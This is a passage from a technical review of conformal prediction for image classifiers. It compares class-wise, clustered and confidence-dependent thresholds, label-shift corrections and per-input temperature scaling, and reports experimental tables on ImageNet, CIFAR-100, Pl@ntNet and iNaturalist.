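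One pair of CIFAR-100 images illustrates why this might help. A network gave its top label a probability of 1.0 for the first image and 0.998 for the second. The first prediction was correct, but the second image's true label ranked 27th. The images' negative free energies differed much more, at 32.5 and 14.1.

The method kept marginal coverage on target over ten trials, and its benefit grew with the target. These are the average sizes of APS sets without and with the energy factor:

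| Images and network | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 3.17 → 3.16 | 6.91 → 6.49 | 25.79 → 22.90 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.60 → 1.66 | 3.99 → 3.84 | 39.08 → 32.93 |
| Places365 (scenes), ResNet-50 | 7.56 → 7.11 | 14.28 → 12.98 | 46.81 → 40.73 |
| CIFAR-100, unevenly sized training classes, ResNet-56 | 8.44 → 7.41 | 17.22 → 13.30 | 45.10 → 34.78 |

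Unlike temperature scaling of an overconfident network, the energy factor usually made APS sets smaller. It also doesn't change the stated probabilities, so these results don't show the effect of better calibration. As with ConfTS, smaller sets at the same marginal coverage don't establish better conditional coverage.

The energy factor had its largest effect on inputs unlike the training data. The CIFAR-100 network was given photographs of scenes from Places365, which none of its 100 labels fit. With a 90% coverage target, APS returned an average of 6.2 labels without the energy factor and 86.8 with it. A user could at least tell from a list that long that something was wrong. With RAPS, which penalizes long lists, the average rose only from 3.7 to 5.5.

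## Experiments that set thresholds class by class

Temperature scaling changes the probabilities and leaves the conformal recipe alone. Class-wise thresholds do the reverse. The network's forecasts stay as they are, but each class k gets its own cut-off qₖ, which is the ⌈(nₖ + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score among the nₖ threshold cases that truly belong to it. A label k enters the set for input x when s(x, k) ≤ qₖ. As Vovk proved, exchangeability then ensures

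P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = k) ≥ 1 − α for every class k.

This applies the ranking argument for marginal coverage within one class. Nobody has to know the new patient's diagnosis beforehand, because the method compares each candidate label's score with that label's own threshold, and the true label is one of the candidates.

The method needs at least 1/α − 1 threshold cases in each class, which is 9 for a 90% target, 19 for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target. With fewer cases, the threshold is infinite and the class enters every prediction set. For example, with α = 0.1 and nine cases, the required rank is ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the largest of the nine scores. With eight cases, the required rank is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores.

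Slightly more data makes the threshold finite but not reliable. If a class's threshold is set from ten randomly drawn cases with a 90% target, the chance that its coverage falls below 80% is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 1,000 such classes, roughly 107 would fall below 80%.

### Sharing a threshold between similar classes

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* proposes a compromise between one threshold for everything and one for each class:

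1. Split the threshold data at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, describe each class by a few quantiles of its true-label scores, from the median up to the 90% level.
3. Group classes with similar quantiles, using k-means and giving more weight to classes with more data.
4. In the second part, compute one threshold per cluster from the pooled cases of its classes.

Classes with too little data to describe go into a leftover group, which uses the overall threshold. Each proper cluster has at least 90% coverage as a whole. The guarantee for a single class is weaker. Its coverage is at least 1 − α − ε if the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in its cluster differ by at most ε.

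The study compared the three approaches with a 90% target and averaged results over ten random splits. Its iNaturalist task was to recognise 663 families of organisms, each with at least 250 images, which is far easier than recognising species. The table gives the LAC results, with average class gaps in percentage points.

| Images | Threshold cases per class, on average | Gap: single | Gap: class-wise | Gap: clustered | Size: single | Size: class-wise | Size: clustered |
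|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 354 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet | 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 23.0 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet | 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| iNaturalist families | 10 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 469 | 3.1 |
| iNaturalist families | 20 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 364 | 3.4 |
| iNaturalist families | 75 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 55.3 | 3.8 |

Class-wise thresholds are the only ones with a guarantee for each class, but with ten cases per class they had the largest gap, partly because overcoverage also adds to the gap. If the number of cases per class varies as in random sampling, about a third of the 1,000 ImageNet classes have fewer than nine cases. These classes are included in every set, so they have 100% coverage and make up most of the 354 labels.

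Clustering helped most with 20 to 50 cases per class. The study advises using a single threshold when there are fewer than ten cases per class, and it recommends class-wise thresholds without reservation only when even the rarest class has about 100. Changing the score can matter as much as changing the thresholds. On ImageNet, with 75 cases per class, APS with a single threshold had a slightly smaller gap than clustered LAC, but its sets contained about 26 labels.

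### Adding a limit on rank

Shi, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Class-wise Coverage via Augmented Label Rank Calibration*, keep a threshold for each class but also require a label to rank high enough in the network's forecast. They point out that a class threshold of 0.85 on the APS score can exclude a label that the network ranks first with probability 0.9, yet include the same label for another image where it ranks fifth. Their method, RC3P, sets the rank limit separately for each class.

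For example, a network that classifies seven skin conditions might rank melanoma among its top two labels for 94% of true melanomas. If a prediction set includes melanoma only when it ranks in the top two and its score passes a threshold, the rank limit misses 6% of true melanomas. To keep total misses to at most 10%, the threshold can miss at most another 4%, so one computes it for 96% coverage instead of 90%.

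The stricter score threshold needs at least 24 melanomas instead of nine. With fewer than 24, the threshold is infinite and only the rank limit has any effect. This still improves on the plain class-wise method, which would put melanoma in every set.

Shi and colleagues report that RC3P achieved class-conditional coverage on four datasets with sets 26% smaller on average than those from plain class-wise thresholds. But according to *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, these tests used imbalanced training data and balanced threshold and test data, so rare classes had as many threshold cases as common ones. The proof also assumes that the share of misses at each rank is known. In practice one has to estimate it, and estimating it from the threshold data breaks exchangeability.

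### Thousands of species

Plant identification lacks the data that these methods need. Pl@ntNet-300K contains photographs of 1,081 plant species, and iNaturalist-2018 covers 8,142 species of many kinds of organism. Most photographs of the rare species are used to train the network. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, 105 of the plant species and 606 of the iNaturalist species had no photographs for setting a threshold.

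Their first method uses the ratio score from the section on counterexamples, which is a label's probability divided by the frequency of its class. It sets a single threshold on this ratio from the threshold data, which gives each class its own probability cut-off. If a species that makes up 1% of photographs needs a probability of 0.2 to be included in the prediction set, one that makes up 0.01% needs only 0.002.

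Their second method averages the class-wise threshold and the single one:

threshold for class k = τ × qₖ + (1 − τ) × q.

Where qₖ is infinite, they replace it with 1, the largest possible LAC score. Even a small weight on the single threshold makes a large difference. If q is 0.9 and τ is 0.99, a class without data gets a threshold of 0.999, so it enters a set only if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.001. At τ = 1 it would enter every set. The guaranteed marginal coverage drops to 1 − 2α. Each original threshold excludes the true label with probability at most α, and a label that passes both also passes their weighted average.

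Ding and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 for each dataset and applied all methods to that model's forecasts, with a 90% coverage target. Average class coverage is the macro-coverage defined earlier. The last column gives the share of classes whose measured coverage was at most 50%.

| Pl@ntNet-300K | Set size | Marginal coverage | Average class coverage | Badly covered classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
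| Single threshold | 1.57 | 90.7% | 52.5% | 38.9% |
| Class-wise | 780 | 91.2% | 97.6% | 0% |
| Clustered | 1.57 | 88.2% | 51.3% | 39.8% |
| Ratio score | 2.57 | 90.2% | 75.5% | 16.7% |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.9 | 2.24 | 90.1% | 67.1% | 24.8% |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.99 | 3.95 | 90.5% | 78.5% | 15.1% |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.999 | 7.58 | 90.8% | 85.6% | 9.8% |

| iNaturalist-2018 | Set size | Marginal coverage | Average class coverage | Badly covered classes |
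|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 10.9 | 90.2% | 84.9% | 5.8% |
| Class-wise | 7,430 | 95.4% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Clustered | 8.4 | 88.0% | 84.5% | 5.9% |
| Ratio score | 11.3 | 90.0% | 87.5% | 4.2% |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.9 | 16.8 | 90.7% | 89.1% | 3.4% |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.99 | 31.1 | 92.3% | 92.4% | 2.0% |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.999 | 55.8 | 93.4% | 94.7% | 1.0% |

On Pl@ntNet, the single threshold met its marginal target with fewer than two labels per set but covered 421 of the 1,081 species at most half of the time. Class-wise thresholds left no species badly covered, but their sets listed 72% of all species for a typical photograph. The ratio score cut the number of badly covered species to 180 while adding one label per set. It helped much less on iNaturalist, where the single threshold left less undercoverage to correct.

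Clustering failed here because most rare species fell into the leftover group and got the single threshold. It also missed the marginal target, probably because cluster thresholds removed the over-coverage of common species without raising coverage in the leftover group. With a single threshold, that over-coverage makes up for the low coverage of rare species. RC3P did no better. Ding and colleagues found that their own methods gave much better class coverage at any given set size.

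Most species have fewer than ten test photographs, so the estimated share of badly covered classes is imprecise. Ding and colleagues checked their results on reduced datasets with 100 test photographs for each of 330 plant species and 857 iNaturalist species. The averages over classes led to similar conclusions.

They also simulated users who choose one label from the set. An expert who always recognises the right label does best with the class-wise sets, but someone who picks at random from 780 species is almost never right. For plant conservation, they gave extra weight to 33 species at risk. This raised the coverage of those species and made the sets slightly larger, with no visible effect on the coverage of other species.

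*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* takes the opposite approach, with two methods that penalize common classes. One adds a penalty to a common class's score when the class ranks low in the forecast, and the other makes the penalty proportional to the class's frequency. The overall threshold then rises to restore marginal coverage, so the prediction sets include more rare labels. With APS on an imbalanced version of ImageNet, the proportional penalty reduced the average class gap from 19.0 to 15.9 points at a similar set size. It is unclear how much of either gap is due to chance, because the study's two versions of ImageNet average 8.4 and 2.5 test images per class. With two images per class, chance alone produces a gap of about 16 points.

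### Classes with no threshold data

Octadion and colleagues proposed in October 2026 to predict the missing thresholds. The last layer of a typical network holds one row of weights for each class, and classes with similar rows are easy to confuse. Their method, Predicted Class Correction, uses this information in four steps:

1. For each class with enough threshold cases, compute the difference between its own threshold and the overall one.
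2. Fit a linear regression that predicts this difference from nine numbers, such as the length of the class's row, its distance to neighbouring rows and the frequency of the class.
3. Apply the regression to every class, including those without data, but use only a fraction of the predicted correction.
4. Shift all thresholds by one common amount so that marginal coverage returns to the target.

They tested it on ImageNet by removing every case used to set thresholds for 300 classes, and compared methods at the same average set size. The worst coverage among the 300 classes rose by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0). An oracle that knew the test labels gained 14.0 points. None of eight existing methods produced a gain distinguishable from zero, and two of them could not assign these classes a threshold. For one class, the probability required to include it in a prediction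 set fell from 3.4% to 1.9%, which raised its coverage from 66% to 75%.

The fraction in step 3 was about a tenth. Using the full correction instead lowered worst-class coverage by 58 points, because one badly predicted threshold can sharply lower the minimum. The form of the regression may not matter much. Grouping classes by the same nine numbers and giving each group one threshold gained 5.4 points, which the experiment could not distinguish from 5.8.

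The evidence is thinner for classes that are truly rare. The 300 ImageNet classes had no threshold data but kept their training images, so the network was still well trained on them. On Pl@ntNet, the method showed an improvement of 1.9 points only after Octadion and colleagues restricted the test to species with at least 75 test photographs; 34 of those species had no threshold data. On iNaturalist, the chosen fraction was zero in every split, so the method left the single threshold unchanged. No method can guarantee coverage for a class without threshold data, and the marginal guarantee here applies only to a population of classes that have such data.

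### What happened to calibration

These studies of thresholds report coverage and set size but no calibration error, such as the ECE. The results of Ding and colleagues still show that a network's calibration does not determine the class coverage of its sets. All the methods in each table use the same network and the same forecasts, so any measure of calibration has the same value in every row, yet average class coverage on Pl@ntNet ranges from 51% to 98%.

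It remains open whether calibrating the network first would help. Octadion and colleagues argue that it can't equalise coverage between classes, because a change to the score affects all classes at once and only class-specific thresholds can treat them differently. This argument applies better to temperature scaling, which has one parameter, than to vector scaling, which fits parameters for each class. Yet temperature scaling also made APS coverage somewhat more even in the previous section's experiments. Octadion and colleagues compared ordinary softmax scores with three ways of combining predictions for altered copies of an image, and the worst class coverage was between 49% and 53% for all four. None of the four was a calibration method, and with about 25 test images per class, the test had little chance of detecting an improvement.

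Calibration probably matters more for the ratio score than for class-wise thresholds. If a network halves the probability of one species in every photograph, that species' threshold adjusts, so the species still enters the same sets. With the ratio score, the shared threshold would barely move, so the species would drop out of many sets. Nobody has tested how often networks make such errors for rare species in these datasets.

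### When class frequencies change

Medical statistics makes a similar distinction between sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, and positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. Class-conditional coverage is a kind of sensitivity, since for melanoma it is the share of true melanomas whose prediction sets include melanoma. Calibration resembles predictive value, since it depends on how many patients given a melanoma probability of 0.3 have a melanoma. If a disease becomes rarer but looks the same, sensitivity stays the same and predictive value falls.

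For example, suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of melanomas and nevi, and photographs come in three kinds. A network's melanoma probabilities are exactly right for this clinic. Then a second clinic, where melanomas make up only 10% of cases, starts using the network.

| Photograph | Share of melanomas | Share of nevi | Prediction set | Stated melanoma probability | True frequency at 50% | True frequency at 10% |
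|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 72% | 8% | {melanoma} | 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| Unclear | 20% | 20% | {melanoma, nevus} | 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| Harmless-looking | 8% | 72% | {nevus} | 0.1 | 10% | 1.2% |

The sets contain the true label for 72% + 20% = 92% of melanomas and also for 92% of nevi. These rates are the same at both clinics, so marginal coverage is 92% at each. But the set {melanoma} is correct for 90% of the patients who receive it at the first clinic and for only half of them at the second. A doctor sees the set but not the true class, so she can't use the per-class coverage, which is the same at both clinics, to judge the set in front of her.

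The ECE would not reveal the problem. At the second clinic, 80% of cases have a confidence of 0.9. In these cases, the network's nevus predictions are right more than 90% of the time and its melanoma predictions less than 90% of the time, but together they are right exactly 90% of the time.

If each class looks the same at both clinics, Bayes' rule gives the correction. One multiplies each probability by the ratio of new to old class frequency, which is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 for melanoma and 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 for nevi, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a suspicious photograph,

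(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 1.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.36 = 0.5.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, analysed how this kind of change affects both probabilities and prediction sets. Class-wise thresholds keep their guarantee without adjustment, but a single threshold does not. If a single threshold covers 97% of melanomas and 83% of nevi, marginal coverage is 90% at the first clinic but 0.1 × 97% + 0.9 × 83% = 84.4% at the second. Podkopaev and Ramdas also ran a simulation in which the frequencies of three classes changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. The standard sets fell short of their target coverage even though the probabilities were exactly right for the original population. Standard sets also fell short with a neural network that graded white wines.

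A single threshold can be made valid again by weighting each threshold case by the frequency ratio of its class. The new frequencies can come from unlabelled data. If the network in the example picks a side at random for unclear photographs, it labels 82% of melanomas and 18% of nevi as melanoma. If it labels 24.4% of the second clinic's photographs as melanoma, the share m of melanomas there solves

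0.82 × m + 0.18 × (1 − m) = 0.244,

so m = 0.1. With frequencies estimated in this way, coverage in both experiments came close to the target. The guarantee then holds only in the limit of unlimited data for the estimate, whereas the one for class-wise thresholds holds for any amount of data.

Reweighted probabilities are more sensitive to errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that the calibration error after reweighting is at most the original error multiplied by twice the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, plus a term for errors in the weights. In the example, the multiplier is 2 × 1.8 ÷ 0.2 = 18, so the bound allows a small calibration error at the first clinic to become a large one at the second.

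Dividing the odds of melanoma by nine for every photograph is the same as adding a constant to one logit. As the section on counterexamples explained, this does not change class-wise prediction sets when there are two classes and the sets use the LAC score. A clinic could therefore correct the probabilities it displays and keep its prediction sets. But both the correction and the coverage guarantee fail if the second clinic uses a different camera or sees melanomas at an earlier stage, because melanomas then no longer look the same.

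## Experiments that set thresholds by confidence

In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) grouped test images by the network's confidence and by the rank it gave the true label, then plotted the coverage of each combination. Even after temperature scaling, standard prediction sets had poor coverage where the network was confident but wrong and ranked the true label far down its list.

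A short list of wrong labels, given with high confidence, is probably the most dangerous output a diagnostic classifier can give. But the plot is weaker evidence of a fault in the prediction sets than it looks, because the rank depends on the true label, which nobody knows when the set is formed.

### Why confident errors are always poorly covered

If the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is exactly right for every photograph that receives it, the set {nevus, melanoma} meets a 90% coverage target for each of these photographs. Its coverage is 100% when the true label ranks first or second and 0% when it ranks third. If all photographs had these three probabilities in some order, 90% coverage at every rank would require including the label at each rank 90% of the time, so the sets would contain an average of 2.7 of the 3 labels.

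The same thing happens within a confidence level. Let a be the accuracy of the top label at that level, and let v be the coverage among the errors. If every set includes the top label, coverage at that level is a + (1 − a) × v. It equals the target exactly when

v = (1 − α − a) ÷ (1 − a).

For a 90% target, this gives:

| Accuracy at this confidence | Coverage among errors that gives 90% overall |
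|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 85% | 33% |
| 90% | 0% |

If accuracy rises with confidence, perfect coverage at every confidence level requires coverage among errors to fall as confidence rises. A calibrated classifier with ideal sets would produce much the same pattern as in the plot.

The pattern does indicate a fault when accuracy at some confidence level is below the target and the sets do not make up for it. If a network is right on 80% of the images with a confidence of 0.95 and gives each of them a single label, coverage there is 80%. One can detect that failure from confidence, without the rank. A failure can also affect only some of the confident images, and finding them then requires a second variable, preferably one known before the label is.

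### A trust score in place of the rank

Kaur and colleagues use the trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. It compares the classifier with a simple rival that assigns each input to the class of its nearest training example:

trust(x) = (distance from x to the nearest other class) ÷ (distance from x to the predicted class).

Suppose a network predicts nevus for a photograph, and the nearest nevus in the training data is at distance 2 while the nearest melanoma is at distance 1. The trust score is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. A score below 1 means that the nearest example belongs to a class other than the predicted one, so the prediction is suspect whatever the network's confidence. Jiang and colleagues first remove the examples in the sparsest regions of each class so that odd or mislabelled examples don't dominate the distances. They skipped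 this step on larger datasets and still obtained reasonable results.

Under assumptions about how the classes are distributed, Jiang and colleagues prove that a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class. This agreement does not guarantee a low chance of error. If a photograph's true class probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the Bayes-optimal choice has a 50% chance of being wrong, and a network that makes the same choice has the same chance of error even though its trust score can be high.

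Distances also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the trust score identified correct predictions better than confidence did when inputs had few or moderately many features, but high-dimensional inputs were harder. Their bound on the error in locating the dense part of a class shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(2D)) for n examples in D dimensions. With D = 10, halving the bound takes about a million times as much data. If the examples lie on or near a surface of lower dimension, the rate depends on that dimension instead of D. For images, measuring distances in the later layers of a network generally helped.

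Replacing the rank with the trust score makes the condition usable, but Kaur and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two. Sets with correct coverage at every level of trust can therefore still omit the true label in most cases where the classifier is confidently wrong and ranks that label far down.

### Thresholds that vary with confidence and trust

The method of Kaur and colleagues lets the threshold depend on confidence and trust, and fits it with the procedure of Gibbs and colleagues from the section on proofs:

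1. Compute the confidence and trust score of each threshold case, along with the conformal score of its true label.
2. Choose a family of functions g(confidence, trust) that may serve as thresholds.
3. For a new input, refit the function with each candidate label's score included, and keep the labels whose scores do not exceed the fitted threshold.

The trust score is computed from the training data, so it is a fixed function of the input that does not depend on the data used to set the thresholds. The guarantee therefore holds even if the trust score is poor, but it then concerns a less interesting variable.

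What the method guarantees depends on the family in step 2. For their formal result on groups, Kaur and colleagues divide confidence into bins and trust into bins, and the threshold is a number for the confidence bin plus a number for the trust bin. This guarantees coverage in every confidence bin and in every trust bin, but not in their intersections. With four equally common combinations and a 90% target, it would allow the following result:

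| | High trust | Low trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Low confidence | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Average | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The method is meant to protect confident predictions with low trust, but they have only 80% coverage here. A separate threshold for each combination of confidence and trust would correct this shortfall, though it would require fitting more thresholds.

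In the experiments, the family consisted of polynomials of degree five instead of bins. Gibbs and colleagues prove that coverage is then at least 1 − α after weighting the population by any polynomial in the family that is never negative. Let c be the confidence and t the trust score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the family includes products of the two variables, one permitted weight is

w = c³ × (1 − t)².

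At a confidence of 0.9, a case with t = 0.1 has 81 times the weight of a case with t = 0.9. The weighted average therefore mostly reflects predictions with low trust, and among those it gives more weight to the confident ones. The region it averages over still has no sharp edges, because no polynomial is 1 inside a bin and 0 everywhere outside it, so the theorem gives no exact guarantee for any bin.

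A full polynomial of degree five in two variables has 21 coefficients, which is few enough to fit comfortably with thousands of threshold cases. For continuous scores, the weighted coverage exceeds the target by at most

(number of coefficients ÷ (n + 1)) × (expected largest weight ÷ average weight).

With 9,999 threshold cases, a largest weight of 1 and an average weight of 0.05, this is 0.0021 × 20, or about 4 percentage points. If a richer family has at least n + 1 coefficients, the fitted function can pass through every score, including that of the candidate label, so every label enters every set. Gibbs and colleagues avoid this by penalizing complicated functions. This makes the coverage guarantee approximate, but they can estimate the error for each weight.

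Kaur and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, on the Places365 scene dataset, on versions of both with very uneven class sizes, and on Fitzpatrick 17k, a set of clinical skin photographs labelled by skin tone. Compared with standard conformal prediction, the method generally brought coverage closer to the target for individual classes, arbitrary subgroups and demographic groups. The fit did not condition on any of these groups, so confidence and trust evidently carry some information about which groups the standard sets cover too rarely.

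On ImageNet, the average set grew from 4.32 labels to 22.36. An increase is expected when coverage moves from easy images to hard ones, because dropping a second label from an easy image saves one label, while including a true label that ranks thirtieth takes thirty. The weak link between trust and rank probably adds to the increase. Low trust doesn't identify which images have a true label far down the ranking, so the method has to lengthen the sets for all low-trust images. For a person who must read the set, 22 labels may be worse than four with a known weakness.

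### Thresholds for 36 combinations

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, had earlier paired confidence with a different second variable. They call an input atypical if it resembles nothing the network saw in training. Formally, the atypicality of x is

a(x) = −max over classes y of log P(x | y),

so it is high only when x is improbable under every class. They estimate these densities by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to each class in the last hidden layer of the network.

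An atypical photograph can have a higher trust score than a typical one. If the network predicts nevus for a photograph at distance 10 from the nearest nevus and 20 from the nearest melanoma, the trust score is 2, even though the photograph is far from both classes and therefore atypical. A photograph at distance 1 from the nearest nevus and 0.5 from the nearest melanoma is typical, but the same prediction would have a trust score of 0.5.

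Calibration also varies with atypicality. Among ImageNet images that a network classified with similar confidence, it was right less often on the atypical ones. For a ResNet50, temperature scaling left an ECE of 1.8% on the most typical fifth of the images and 4.9% on the least typical fifth. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a temperature to each group separately, the more atypical groups needed higher temperatures. A single temperature fits the average of these groups, so it leaves the network overconfident on atypical images.

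For prediction sets, they started from temperature-scaled forecasts and divided the threshold data into six groups by confidence and six by atypicality. They then set a separate APS or RAPS threshold for each of the 36 combinations. Applying the standard procedure to each combination avoids the problem with intersections, but each combination needs enough data. They used half of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to set thresholds, an average of about 700 images per combination, far more than the 19 required for their 95% target.

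With a single threshold, APS and RAPS both met the marginal target but under-covered images with low confidence or high atypicality. The separate thresholds improved coverage in these groups. Their effect on the average set size of a ResNet50 depended on the score:

| Score | Single threshold | 36 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| APS | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| RAPS | 4.2 | 9.1 |

More even coverage thus made APS sets about a quarter smaller, presumably because many of the long APS lists were longer than necessary. RAPS has the opposite problem, because its penalty on rank shortens the long lists required for uncertain images. With the penalty of 0.1 per rank after the first and a threshold of 1.2, a calibrated forecast of (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) gives scores of 0.9, 1.06 and 1.2, so all three labels enter and coverage is 100%. A calibrated forecast that gives ten labels a probability of 0.1 each reaches a score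 of 1.1 at the sixth label and 1.3 at the seventh, so its set stops at six labels and covers 60%. Separate RAPS thresholds shortened the lists for confident images and lengthened them for uncertain ones.

APS has no such penalty, so its undercoverage must have another cause. The remaining overconfidence on atypical images is a likely one, because when a forecast is overconfident, its probabilities add up to the APS threshold after too few labels.

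Angelopoulos and colleagues, in the paper that introduced RAPS, had reported the reverse for APS, with too little coverage for easy images and too much for hard ones. Differences between the two experiments could explain the opposite results. Angelopoulos and colleagues grouped images by set size and allowed empty sets, which lower the coverage of easy images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues always kept the top label, so coverage of confident images could not fall below the network's accuracy on those images. They also note that keeping the top label can raise marginal coverage above the target when a network is very confident on most images.

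### Low confidence or confident errors?

The two studies seem to disagree about where coverage fails. Yuksekgonul and colleagues locate the problem at low confidence, and Kaur and colleagues at high confidence. But the first result concerns all images at a given confidence, and the second concerns only those the network got wrong. Both can hold for the same sets, as in this example with 1,000 images and a 95% target:

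| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 500 | 500 |
| Top label correct | 485 | 300 |
| Errors | 15 | 200 |
| Errors whose set contains the true label | 0 | 165 |
| Coverage of all images | 97% | 93% |
| Coverage of errors | 0% | 82.5% |

Marginal coverage is exactly 95%. Coverage is above the target for images the classifier is confident about and below it for images it is unsure about, which account for 35 of the 50 missed labels. Yet when the classifier is wrong, the prediction set still contains the true label for most of the unsure images but for none of the confident ones.

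Setting the threshold by confidence alone would raise coverage for the low-confidence images but not for the 15 high-confidence errors, because coverage for the high-confidence images is already above the target. A second variable can help if it separates some of these errors from the other high-confidence images. Suppose 50 of the high-confidence images have low trust, and these include 10 of the 15 errors, so their coverage is 80%. To reach 95%, their sets would have to include the true label for an average of 7.5 of the 10 errors, which would raise coverage among all high-confidence errors from 0% to 50%. The method cannot distinguish the other five errors from ordinary high-confidence predictions, so it would not lengthen their sets.

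### Correct coverage without correct probabilities

Confidence-conditional coverage is an average over patients with similar confidence, so it does not guarantee coverage for each class or each patient. Hitting the coverage target exactly can also be undesirable when confidence is high. If the network is right 98% of the time at some confidence level, reducing coverage to 90% means returning an empty set for about one patient in twelve at that level. It is more sensible to keep the top label and accept the extra coverage.

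The guarantee also doesn't establish whether the confidence is accurate. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (Laplante, 2026) proves a result that helps explain why. For independent cases, split conformal prediction has the same coverage at every input, for every coverage target and every amount of threshold data, if and only if the true label's score has the same distribution at every input. The same argument holds with confidence in place of the input. Coverage at a given confidence level differs from marginal coverage by at most the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of scores at that level and the overall one.

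Full calibration is one way to meet this condition, since it makes randomized APS scores uniform for every forecast. Another is to replace any score with its percentile among true-label scores at the same confidence. The percentiles have the same distribution at every confidence level, whatever the original probabilities were. Using one threshold for the percentiles is equivalent to using a different threshold for the original scores at each confidence level. This leaves the forecast and its calibration error unchanged. Laplante proposes a correction of this kind that conditions on the whole input.

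Networks A and B, in the section on measurement, showed that calibration and conditional coverage can each occur without the other, but the networks differed in both their forecasts and their rules for forming sets. The following example separates the effects of forecasts and rules, using two equally common kinds of photograph. The three diagnoses have true frequencies of 80%, 15% and 5% in the first kind, and 60%, 30% and 10% in the second. A calibrated network forecasts these frequencies. An overconfident network forecasts 95%, 4% and 1% for the first kind, and 70%, 25% and 5% for the second. The coverage target is 85%.

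With a single LAC threshold, the prediction sets from either network contain one label for the first kind and two for the second kind. With separate randomized thresholds, a third of the sets for the first kind and five sixths of the sets for the second kind include the second label.

| | Single threshold | Separate thresholds by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated network | ECE 0, coverage 80% and 90% | ECE 0, coverage 85% and 85% |
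| Overconfident network | ECE 0.125, coverage 80% and 90% | ECE 0.125, coverage 85% and 85% |

The ECE depends only on the choice of network, and the coverage depends only on the choice of thresholds. The calibrated network with a single threshold misses the coverage target by five points at both confidence levels. The overconfident network with separate thresholds meets the target at both levels, but it still displays a confidence of 0.95 for diagnoses that are right 80% of the time. A doctor who relied on its prediction sets would get the target coverage, but one who relied on its top diagnosis and the displayed confidence would be wrong four times as often as she expected.

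## Experiments that use coverage to correct the stated probability

Separate thresholds for each confidence level can give prediction sets the right coverage, but the network still reports a confidence of 0.95 for diagnoses that are right 80% of the time. Measuring coverage provides the information needed to correct this number, because the coverage of a one-label set is the accuracy of its label. Researchers have used this information to change the forecast, the set, or the coverage level reported to the user.

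### A temperature for every input

Kazantsev and colleagues change the forecast. Let H(x) be the shortest list of top labels whose forecast probabilities add up to at least 1 − α. A classifier has cumulative mass calibration at level α if

P(Y ∈ H(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

and cumulative mass calibration without qualification if this holds for every α. They measure the error at one level, the α-CMCE, as the absolute difference between the coverage of H(X) and 1 − α. For all levels together, they take every list of top labels for every test case. The forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) contributes lists with total probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 1. After sorting all lists into bins by total probability, they compute the cumulative mass calibration error:

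CMCE = Σ over bins of (lists in bin ÷ all lists) × |coverage in bin − average total probability in bin|.

The α-CMCE is an odd measure of error, because it can be above zero for a perfect forecast. Suppose every photograph has true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the network forecasts exactly these. For an 80% target, H(x) then contains two labels and covers 90%, so the α-CMCE is 10 points.

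Their algorithm fits a separate temperature for each input:

1. Form the conformal set C(x) in the usual way.
2. If C(x) is empty or contains every label, leave the forecast unchanged.
3. Otherwise, find the temperature at which the probabilities of the labels in C(x) add up to 1 − α, or to the smallest possible total above it.

The set's total probability falls steadily as the temperature rises, so a binary search finds the right temperature quickly. For example, with the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), an 80% target and the set {nevus, melanoma}, the two probabilities add up to 0.9, which is above the target. They add up to 0.807 at T = 2 and 0.80 at T = 2.13, where the forecast becomes (0.46, 0.34, 0.20). If the set were {nevus}, the algorithm would instead sharpen the forecast to (0.80, 0.18, 0.02), at T = 0.47.

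The table shows the main results in percentage points. "One temperature for CMCE", a simpler method from the same paper, picks a single temperature for all inputs by minimizing the CMCE.

| Images and method | ECE | CMCE | α-CMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, uncorrected | 14.17 | 1.29 | 8.09 |
| CIFAR-100, temperature scaling | 2.85 | 0.45 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-100, one temperature for CMCE | 3.92 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
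| CIFAR-100, temperature per input | 4.26 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
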